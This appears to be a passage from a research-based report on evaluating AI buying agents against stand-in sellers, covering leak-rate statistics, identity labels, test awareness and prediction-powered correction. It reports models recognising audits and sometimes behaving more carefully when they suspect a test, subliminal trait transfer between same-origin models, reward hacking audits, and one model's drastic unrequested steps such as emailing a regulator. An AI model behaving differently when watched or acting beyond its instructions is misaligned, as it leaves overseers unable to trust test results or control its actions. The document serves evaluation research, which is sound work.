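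PNAS published the study in August 2026. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the researchers advise testing a range of group sizes instead of one. Flint sees no reason to think collusion or deception is unaffected by group size, but the experiment measured only choices between words, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model.

Group size may matter less once a group is fairly large. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. For three models, this tendency stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the agents' own leaning tended to weaken. The paper concludes that larger groups are at least as prone to collective misalignment as groups of 50. A company that plans to run 50 buying agents in one market should therefore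 test groups of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and not assume that a small test overstates the risk.

### How near-duplicates distort an average

A large set of partners may contain less variety than its size suggests. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that agents that look different may have identical skills, and that adding copies of an agent's weaker opponents raises its Elo rating. Duplicate partners can skew an average leak rate in the same way. In an invented example, a company compares two buying agents, X and Y, using three sellers.

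| Seller's tactic | Agent X leaks | Agent Y leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Announces deadlines | 10% | 3% |
| Keeps asking about the budget | 2% | 6% |
| Tries one price after another | 3% | 3% |
| Average of the three sellers | 5% | 4% |
| Average after adding three more sellers that keep asking | 3.5% | 5% |

Agent Y looks safer with three sellers, but agent X looks safer with six, even though neither agent has changed. The three sellers the company added all test the same weakness as one it already had, perhaps because persistent questioning is the easiest tactic to write into a prompt.

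A rating is clone-invariant if adding copies can't change it. Balduzzi and colleagues achieve this with a method called Nash averaging, which turns the table into a game. One player picks a buying agent and wants few leaks, and an opponent picks a seller and wants many. Each may choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other no way to do better. With three sellers, the opponent's best plan is to pick the deadline seller with probability 4/11 and the persistent one with probability 7/11. Each agent's rating is its average leak rate under that plan:

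$$X:\ \tfrac{4}{11}(10) + \tfrac{7}{11}(2) \approx 4.9\%, \qquad Y:\ \tfrac{4}{11}(3) + \tfrac{7}{11}(6) \approx 4.9\%.$$

If the company adds three copies of the persistent seller, the four identical sellers split the 7/11 probability among them, and both ratings stay the same. The tie is reasonable because each agent has a weakness that the other largely lacks.

Nash averaging requires two players with exactly opposed interests, but many interactions between agents involve more players, whose interests partly overlap. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended clone-invariant ratings to such cases. Their method looks for a joint plan, a set of probabilities for every combination of choices, under which no player would gain by committing to some fixed choice instead. Among such plans, it selects those where switching would cost the players most. The rating of a choice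 $a'$ is the average change in a player's payoff from switching to it:

$$r(a') = \sum_a \sigma^*(a)\left[G(a', a_{-}) - G(a)\right],$$

where $\sigma^*(a)$ is the plan's probability for the combination $a$, $G$ is the player's payoff, and $a_-$ stands for what the others choose. Switching to an exact copy changes the payoff by exactly the same amount, so the copy gets the same rating, and Marris and colleagues prove that all other ratings stay the same too. When they applied the method to language models' scores on 18 tasks, four models tied for first place, each of them strong on a different task.

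These ratings don't estimate how often a leak will happen in deployment. In the laptop example, the seller that tries one price after another gets a weight of zero because it causes few leaks. If most real sellers bargain that way, the true leak rate is about 3 percent, not 4.9. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks, and that a method that ignores copies can't give common or important tasks more weight.

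Exact copies are also rare. Two nearly identical sellers will show slightly different leak rates, if only by chance, and the opponent in the game will favour whichever seller looks worse. If one of the persistent sellers happened to get a leak rate of 7 percent from agent Y instead of 6, both ratings would rise to about 5.3 percent.

A simpler way to estimate a leak rate is to group sellers by tactic, average the rate within each group, and weight the groups by how common the company expects them to be. Nash averaging is more useful for choosing between agents when nobody knows which counterparts they will face.

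### When the average hides a dangerous pairing

Even after duplicates are removed, an average can hide which sellers an agent leaks to. Suppose 19 of the company's 20 sellers bargain in ordinary prose, and one sends an order form with a field for "maximum approved price". Agent X tends to fill in every field, so it would tend to leak the maximum price to that seller. Agent Y leaks occasionally, whoever the seller is.

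| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate with each of the 19 sellers | 0.5% | 4% |
| Leak rate with the seller that sends a form | 60% | 4% |
| Average over the 20 sellers | 3.5% | 4% |
| Worst case | 60% | 4% |

A company that looked only at the average leak rates would choose agent X, but those averages are based on one seller in 20 sending a form. If a quarter of real sellers do, agent X will leak in about 15 percent of negotiations. If the company deals with a single seller, the rate will be either 0.5 or 60 percent, depending on whether that seller sends a form.

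With 15 negotiations per seller, agent X would leak about nine times to the seller with the form and once or twice to all the others combined. The company would have seen the problem in this test just by reporting the results for each seller, along with the average, the worst case and the spread.

The worst case is less reliable than the average because it is the most extreme of many uncertain numbers. If an agent's true leak rate is 1 percent with each of 20 sellers and the company runs 300 negotiations with each, there is a roughly even chance that the agent will leak seven or more times with at least one seller, when three leaks are expected. Before reporting such a result, the company should repeat the test with that seller and estimate the rate from the new runs alone. Too few runs per seller can also make a leak rate look too low. Fifteen negotiations without a leak are still compatible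 with a leak rate of up to 18 percent with that seller.

Testing against a varied set of sellers protects the company only if some of them resemble the real one in the respects that matter. Without the seller that sends a form, agent X would have had an average and a worst case of 0.5 percent, with no spread, which would have looked like strong evidence of safety. Adding more sellers helps if the company draws them at random from the real market. If 5 percent of real sellers send forms, a random sample of 20 will miss them all 36 percent of the time, and the company would need 59 sellers to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

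But a company usually writes its own test sellers, and it can't include a tactic that nobody there has thought of. If the sellers all bargain in prose, even a hundred of them won't test the order form. Adding examples of real vendors' messages, even a few dozen, may improve the test more than adding another hundred invented personas. The company should also list the tactics its sellers used, so that anyone who knows the vendor sends order forms can see that the test didn't cover them.

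## When the tested agent knows or guesses who its partner is

A stand-in can write exactly what the real seller would write and still give the wrong leak rate. The error bound assumed that the buying agent responds only to the conversation, but the agent's instructions or a message header may name the seller's model. The agent may also suspect that the negotiation is a test. If the company later trains the agent on its negotiations, the result of that training may depend on whether buyer and seller started from the same base model.

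### What a label changes

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) studied labels with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two models each receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it equally. A player gets back 0.8 points for each point it puts in, so it earns most by contributing nothing, but both players earn more if both contribute everything than if neither contributes.

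GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3. The instructions called the partner "another AI agent" in half of the games and falsely gave it the tested model's own name in the other half, so GPT-4o was told it was playing GPT-4o. Each condition had 100 games. The table shows how much the false name changed the average contribution per round, in points out of 10.

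| Instructions to both players | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put collective welfare first | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Rules only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Maximise your own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

The same label made cooperative players less generous and selfish players more generous. Long and Teplica suspect the models were reacting to a partner as capable as themselves, but this seldom appeared in the models' reasoning.

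The way the game presented the label may have added to the effect. It repeated the rules and the partner's name every round, and Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the reminders. In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning. Every average difference then fell below 0.7 points when both players were cooperative or both were selfish.

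In a third experiment, four copies of one model played together, so the label was true. A cooperative Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew its partners were copies. This is the opposite of the first result, but the group also had four players instead of two, so the change can't be attributed to the label being true.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families into groups that had to agree on something, such as a leader. They measured how closely the agents' factions matched their model families, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (a perfect match).

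In leader elections with 12 agents, three from each of four families, the faction score was 0.06 without labels and 0.31 when the agents could see everyone's family. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one, the factions matched the false labels (0.23) but not the true families (0.04). Factions also formed when the labels were colours instead of family names. Across the cooperative tasks, labels lowered the groups' success rate from 96 to 81 percent.

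Giving a stand-in the right label might therefore matter more for reproducing the real partner's alliances than running it on the right model. However, the models were fairly small, and the tasks didn't reward agents for taking sides.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) changed only the labels on the partners, not their messages. They gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7 percent when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6 percent when they were labeled as members of another group. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the rates were 6.7, 8.1 and 5.6 percent, and most of the differences were no longer statistically significant. A tester should therefore give the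 buying agent the same reasoning settings it will have in deployment.

Labels can have a much larger effect when they suggest that the partner will make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar its partner was, from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and never at 100 percent. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Each result is based on only ten samples, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a change from never cooperating to always cooperating.

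A self-play test that tells the agents they are copies could therefore show cooperation that wouldn't occur with the real counterpart. But telling them this doesn't have a large effect in every task. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of models to name the same thing, such as a city, or different things. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, rather than just another language model, changed the rate of matching answers by only about 2 percentage points. A company evidently has to measure the size of a label's effect in the task it cares about.

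### When the agent suspects a test

The judges in the Generalized Turing Test looked for imitations because the testers asked them to. A buying agent has to notice an imitation without being asked, and it may not mention its suspicion. If suspicion makes it more careful, the test underestimates the leak rate. Suppose it leaks in 6 percent of the negotiations it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it suspects. If it suspects 40 percent of the test negotiations but only 5 percent of the real ones, the test will give a leak rate of 4 percent, while the rate in real negotiations is 5.75 percent.

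Most measurements of suspicion come from audits in which one model simulates everything around another. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model plays the users and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave four models pairs of transcripts, each with one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

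The researchers then tried to make the audits more convincing. At each turn, the auditor drafted four possible actions and revised each one twice using criticism from a copy of the tested model. Another copy picked the most realistic version.

| Tested model | Audit chosen as more realistic | After revision | Concerning behaviour after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
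| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

All four models could usually spot the audit when asked, even after the revisions. These figures may still overstate the audits' realism, because *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* found that judges tend to prefer whichever transcript comes second, and that comparing transcripts in pairs can suggest far more realism than the scores the same judges give each transcript separately.

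The rate at which models spot an audit when asked is probably close to an upper limit on how often they suspect one unprompted. The rate at which they mention suspicion in their reasoning is a lower limit. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models did so 17 to 21 percent of the time. Researchers can also look for signs of suspicion in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic also reported significant rates for the later Claude Mythos 5, which did not always state its suspicion.

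Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes clues that reveal a simulated partner. Some can be avoided, such as implausible user behaviour, contradictory tool results and overly obvious temptations, but others are necessary for the test. For example, a stand-in seller can avoid reporting 40 laptops in one message and 400 in the next, but it has to ask about the budget if the test is meant to find out how the buyer responds.

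Making individual messages more realistic may not be enough to disguise a test. In audits for sycophancy, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that doing so didn't make whole audits harder to recognise, because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations still revealed them. Giving the auditor realistic material to work with can help more. In audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, Anthropic's fellows gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of comparisons in which the audit looked more realistic rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent.

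The effect of suspicion on behaviour is less clear. In that experiment, the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. The changes in Petri 2.0 reduced voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47 percent, but rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. Some models took less initiative, apparently because they missed temptations that were now less obvious.

The mixed results of Ahlqvist and colleagues have a similar explanation. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had come largely from drastic steps nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised audits no longer created the situations that led to them. Sonnet 4.6 became more willing to go along with harm that was part of routine work. In both cases, the revisions changed the situation as well as how real it looked, so they can't show the effect of suspicion alone.

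Changing the model's internal activity avoids this problem, because the conversation stays the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions. Anthropic points out that thinking about tests may be part of how the model recognises misuse. For example, a buying agent might refuse to answer a question because it looks like an attempt by a tester or a real seller to extract its limit. It would then refuse in deployment too, so its suspicion would cause no error.

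### Traits that pass between models with the same origin

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for instance, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

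The transfer occurs mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model, probably because the instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. Training a student with the same parameters to reproduce those numbers also tends to strengthen its preference for cats, whereas in a different model the numbers have no such connection.

A stand-in on another base model would therefore miss the effect. Suppose a company plans to train its buying agent on records of its negotiations with a seller, and both agents run on model X. The buyer might pick up some of the seller's traits, even from messages about delivery dates. If the company tests this with a stand-in seller on model Y, it may see no transfer and wrongly conclude that the training is safe. It could make the opposite error if the stand-in runs on X and the real seller doesn't.

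None of this matters unless one agent is trained on the other's outputs, because reading the seller's messages doesn't change the buyer's parameters. Del Giudice and colleagues did find that models rate text from their own family as slightly more probable, even without labels, but this hardly affected whose votes they adopted.

Later work suggests that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained small open-weight models with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50 percent when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only to about 13 percent when the student was tested without the prompt. The effect also depended on the size of the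 addition, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters.

The company shouldn't find this too reassuring. It would probably train and run its buyer with the same system prompt, the condition in which the effect was strongest. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They trained these through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works. Tang and Yen's student models sometimes picked up a teacher's attitude to risk from ordinary science answers.

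### Crossing the true identity with the stated one

To find out whether the label or the partner's behaviour is responsible for a result, the company can vary them independently. Suppose its buying agent runs on model X. It runs the seller's instructions on X and on another model, Y, and each time tells the buyer that the seller runs on X or that it runs on Y. This gives four conditions, here with invented leak rates:

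| | Buyer reads "the seller runs on X" | Buyer reads "the seller runs on Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Seller really runs on X | 6% | 2% |
| Seller really runs on Y | 9% | 5% |

Let $q_{XY}$ be the leak rate when the seller runs on X and the label says Y, and so on. The average effect of changing the label from Y to X is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(q_{XX} - q_{XY}) + (q_{YX} - q_{YY})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(6-2)+(9-5)\right] = 4 \text{ points},$$

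and the average effect of changing the seller's actual model from X to Y is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(q_{YX} - q_{XX}) + (q_{YY} - q_{XY})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(9-6)+(5-2)\right] = 3 \text{ points}.$$

In this example, the buyer is less guarded with a seller it believes to be a copy, and Y is better at getting the buyer to reveal its limit. These two effects almost cancel out when the labels are true, so a company that used only true labels would compare 6 percent with 5 percent and conclude that the partner hardly matters.

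Correcting only one of the errors can make the estimate worse. When the real seller runs on Y and the buyer knows it, the true leak rate is 5 percent. A copy with a true label gives 6 percent, which is close by luck. Changing the copy's label to Y but keeping its model lowers the result to 2 percent.

The label may also matter more with one seller than with the other. If the lower left cell were 15 percent, the label would add 4 points with a seller on X and 10 with a seller on Y, and the company should report both figures instead of their average. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found this kind of interaction in a Qwen model playing repeated games. The model became about 8 points more likely to switch its action when the prompt presented meaningless text as the partner's message, but about 13 points less likely when the presented message was real.

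As with the cross-play matrix, 300 negotiations per cell would leave each average effect uncertain by about 2.6 points. The difference between the label's effects with the two sellers would be uncertain by about 5 points, so measuring it as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many runs.

Many real sellers won't say which model they run on, so the company should usually add a third column with no label. In the labelled columns, the label should appear where it would in deployment, such as in a message header, and no more often than a real system would state it. The company also has to make sure that a stand-in labelled Y doesn't answer "X" if the buyer asks what it is.

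A false label can make the buying agent suspicious, so the company should count how often the agent mentions a test in each of the four cells. If the mentions are mainly in the two cells with false labels, those labels may be lowering the leak rates there, and the averages will not separate the effects cleanly.

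## Correcting and reporting results with a few runs against the real system

If the company can arrange even a few hundred negotiations with the real selling agent, it can use them to correct the leak rate it measured with the stand-in. It can run each scenario once with the stand-in and once with the real seller, which is called a paired run, then count how often the outcomes differ and adjust the rate accordingly. The correction works however different the two sellers are, but it is less useful when the stand-in is poor.

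Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) for researchers who have a few careful measurements and can easily get many predictions from a machine-learning model. In the laptop test, each negotiation with the stand-in serves as a prediction of what would happen in the same scenario with the real seller.

### Correcting the leak rate

Suppose the company runs $N = 2{,}000$ scenarios with the stand-in alone and another $n = 200$ with both sellers. Let $s$ be 1 if the buying agent leaks to the stand-in and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the same for the real seller. The corrected leak rate is

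$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - s_i\right).$$

The first term is the stand-in's leak rate, and the second is the average difference between the two sellers in the paired runs. If the stand-in causes too few leaks, the first term will be too low, but on average the second term exactly offsets the error.

In this invented example, the agent leaks in 4 percent of the 2,000 stand-in runs. The 200 pairs turn out as follows:

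| | Leaks to the stand-in | Doesn't leak to the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks to the real seller | 6 | 8 |
| Doesn't leak to the real seller | 3 | 183 |

The agent leaks 14 times to the real seller and 9 times to the stand-in. The difference is 5 in 200, or 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected leak rate is 6.5 percent. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-s)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{N},$$

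which gives a 95 percent margin of about 3.3 points either way. The 200 real runs alone would give 7 percent, plus or minus about 3.5 points. All 2,000 stand-in runs have therefore added about as much precision as 24 more real runs would have.

The stand-in adds so little because it causes leaks in different scenarios. It missed 8 of the 14 real leaks, and 3 of the 9 leaks it caused didn't happen with the real seller. More stand-in runs would barely help, since 93 percent of the remaining variance comes from the pairs. Even with 200,000 stand-in runs, the margin would be 3.2 points.

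The pairs also don't prove that the stand-in is too easy on the buyer, because the difference of 2.5 points is uncertain by 3.2 points. Using different scenarios for the two sellers would have raised that uncertainty to 4.6 points. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains why pairing helps in simulated economies. When both versions of a simulation start from the same random draws, those draws can't cause a difference between them. The company should likewise give both sellers the same stock levels, order size and delivery date.

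### How the gain depends on agreement

The table below keeps the 14 real leaks and 9 stand-in leaks but changes how many occur in the same scenarios. The margins are in percentage points.

| Leaks in the same scenario | Correlation | Margin with full correction | Margin with weighted correction | Real runs needed for the weighted margin without a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 200 |
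| 3 | 0.22 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 210 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 260 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 460 |

With five or fewer shared leaks, the full correction is less precise than ignoring the stand-in altogether, because it adds the stand-in's random variation to the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the stand-in a weight, $\lambda$, that depends on how useful its predictions are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic scores and human judgments, writes the estimate in a form equivalent to

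$$\hat r_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \lambda s_i\right).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the stand-in, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. Any weight chosen in advance gives the right answer on average. The most precise choice here is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)} \approx 0.57,$$

which gives a leak rate of 6.7 percent, plus or minus 3.1 points.

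*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of real runs a company can save is about the square of the correlation between the stand-in's results and the real system's. With a correlation of 0.51, the company saves about a quarter of its real runs. For a margin of error of 1 percentage point, it would need about 2,500 real runs without a stand-in and about 1,900 with one, however many times it ran the stand-in.

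With few pairs, the company can't estimate the best weight reliably. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rough minimum correlation of $(n/2-2)^{-1/2}$ with $n$ pairs, for a version that splits the pairs in half and uses each half to set the other's weight. The minimum is 0.10 for 200 pairs and 0.35 for 20. The rule assumes bell-shaped data, so it is only a guide for rare leaks.

Even a good stand-in can have a low correlation with the real system. If every scenario had the same 7 percent chance of a leak, luck alone would decide which runs leaked, and a perfect copy of the seller would show no correlation with the original. If instead one scenario in ten caused a leak 70 percent of the time and the rest never did, a perfect copy would have a correlation of 0.68 with the original. If the company ran the copy ten times per scenario and used the average as its prediction, the correlation would rise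 to 0.80, and the saving in real runs would rise from 46 to 65 percent. Repeating stand-in runs can therefore reduce the number of real runs needed, but only if some scenarios are riskier than others.

None of this helps much when there are no leaks. If the agent never leaked in the 2,000 stand-in runs or the 200 pairs, the formula would give a leak rate of zero with a margin of zero, which is clearly too small. By the rule of three, 200 real runs without a leak put the upper limit at 1.5 percent. The leak-free stand-in runs don't lower that limit unless the company has separate evidence that the stand-in would cause the same leaks.

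### Choosing the paired scenarios

The correction is valid only if the paired scenarios represent the rest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the same method for robots and picks the environments for real trials uniformly at random from the simulated ones. If the vendor allowed only small test orders, the pairs would not measure the stand-in's error on large orders.

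The company also needs pairs that it didn't use to build the stand-in. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that training a predictor on the same data used for the correction makes the predictor's errors look too small and the margin too narrow. Adjusting a prompt until the stand-in matches the 200 real runs would have the same effect.

Repeating scenarios also makes the pairs less informative than the planning formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* would predict, because those formulas are for independent cases. The company should use the same procedure to detect leaks with both sellers. If a person reads the real negotiations but a keyword search checks the others, some of the measured difference may come from the checking.

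### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour in unreleased OpenAI models by having them continue real conversations. Another model judged whether each simulated reply contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the same judge checked real replies to test the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

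OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 larger changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. When Williams and colleagues compared the two for GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. The laptop company should make the same comparison, because the stand-in adds little if last year's leak rate predicts the results with the real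 seller just as well.

The researchers registered their first predictions on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release, and revised them on April 20, after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The team later found that it had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 cases per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error improved the score of the no-change forecast. Because the original predictions were on record, readers can see the effect of each revision.

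To find the source of the errors, the team gave GPT-5.4 the beginnings of its own real conversations to continue and compared the results with its actual behaviour. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. A company with access to the real seller can do the same check by running the seller both in the test environment and on the live marketplace. If the leak rates differ, improving the stand-in's messages won't remove that difference.

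After the seller changes, a company can't rely on a correction based on forecast errors for earlier versions. For harassment, the forecasts for three successive models were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying the third forecast by the average ratio of real rate to forecast for the first two models would have given 68, only 8 percent too high. But for advice on violent wrongdoing, the third forecast was exactly right at 15.9, and the same method would have raised it to 43.

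Replaying real conversations made the test hard to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all material from traditional evaluations. Tool use was harder to simulate. At first, a judge picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about chance, when the model simulating the tool results had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, earlier tool results and read-only versions of outside services.

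The method has two limits that matter for the laptop example. It simulated only one reply, though the researchers say early experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement. OpenAI also does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but a failure that depends on a new tool may not appear in old conversations.

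### Reaching the real counterpart

The easiest way to reach another company's model is through its public interface. Several of the experiments with mixed groups used commercial models this way, but with the researchers' own instructions and tools. If the laptop company did the same, it would still lack the vendor's instructions, stock system and notes on past buyers. It therefore needs the vendor's actual agent, ideally through a test account that can't place binding orders and erases the seller's notes between runs. It can protect itself by giving the buying agent an invented price limit, so that a leak doesn't reveal the real one.

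Outside evaluators sometimes get deeper access. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for the exercise reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further exercise from August to October 2026. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could in principle run them against each other, but the first exercise assessed the risk from agents that each developer used internally.

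Outside evaluators often have little time with a model before its release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, notes that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. A week is enough to run 200 automated negotiations, but probably not to build and check a stand-in as well. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

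Developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. They tested the models one at a time and didn't measure how the two companies' agents would treat each other.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the companies came close to a second exchange in 2026. A Chinese news summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says that under the proposed terms each company could have queried the other's released models, but not unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons.

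No public account of these arrangements describes a test in which one developer's agent interacted with another's. Anthropic's multi-agent experiments from August 2026 used groups of Claude agents. The best evidence on mixed groups still comes from researchers who assembled them through public interfaces.

Ehsan points out that a developer might hesitate partly because anyone who can query a model can train a clone on its answers. A vendor might have the same worry about 200 negotiations, which would contain 6,000 of its seller's messages. However, the correction requires only a yes or no for each run. An outside evaluator could run both agents, keep the transcripts and give the company only the outcomes. The company would learn its leak rate but little about what caused the leaks.

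### What to report and when to test again

Readers need to know how testers set up a stand-in to judge its results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a seemingly trivial choice can change results substantially. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a persona that told them to maximise their payoff. Rewriting the persona from a paragraph into a bulleted list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The format made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had only small effects on GPT-5.2.

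A report that says only "we told the seller to maximise its profit" therefore leaves out something that could change the result. For the laptop test, the company should report at least the following:

| Item | What the company should record |
|---|---|
| Exact versions | The model and software version of the buyer, stand-in and real seller, with the dates of the runs |
| Instructions | The full text in its original layout, along with tools, memory and randomness settings |
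| What each agent saw | The messages, any label naming the partner, and how often the buyer mentioned a test |
| Kind of finding | For instance, a leak rate with one vendor's seller for orders of 10 to 500 laptops |
| Checks | Which ones the stand-in passed or failed, and how many versions of it the company tried |
| Paired results | All four counts from the table of pairs, how the company chose the scenarios, and the corrected rate with its margin |
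| Changes that require retesting | Any change to either agent, the stand-in, the test software or the kinds of order |

The kind of finding determines how much evidence the company needs. Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation only explores a possibility, and for the strictest ones when it supports a policy decision. They also ask researchers to list what they left untested, so the company should say, for instance, that it never tried a seller that sends order forms. It should also say whether its checks would have caught a bad stand-in, since the four sets of checks that Zhou and colleagues examined all missed a simulated user that favoured one agent.

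Which runs the company has to repeat depends on what changed. If only the real seller changes, the company can keep its stand-in results and repeat the 200 real runs. If it replaces the stand-in, it has to run the new one on all 2,200 scenarios, but it can keep the real runs if it didn't use them to build the new stand-in. A change to the buying agent or the test software affects both sets of results, so the company has to repeat everything. If its engineers used the 14 real leaks to improve the agent, it also needs new scenarios, because the old ones would mainly test whether those leaks had stopped.

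Small retests can miss a change. If two independent sets of 200 real runs have leak rates near 7 percent, the difference between those rates is uncertain by about 5 percentage points, so a rise to 10 percent could be mistaken for chance variation. When only the seller has changed, reusing the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise.

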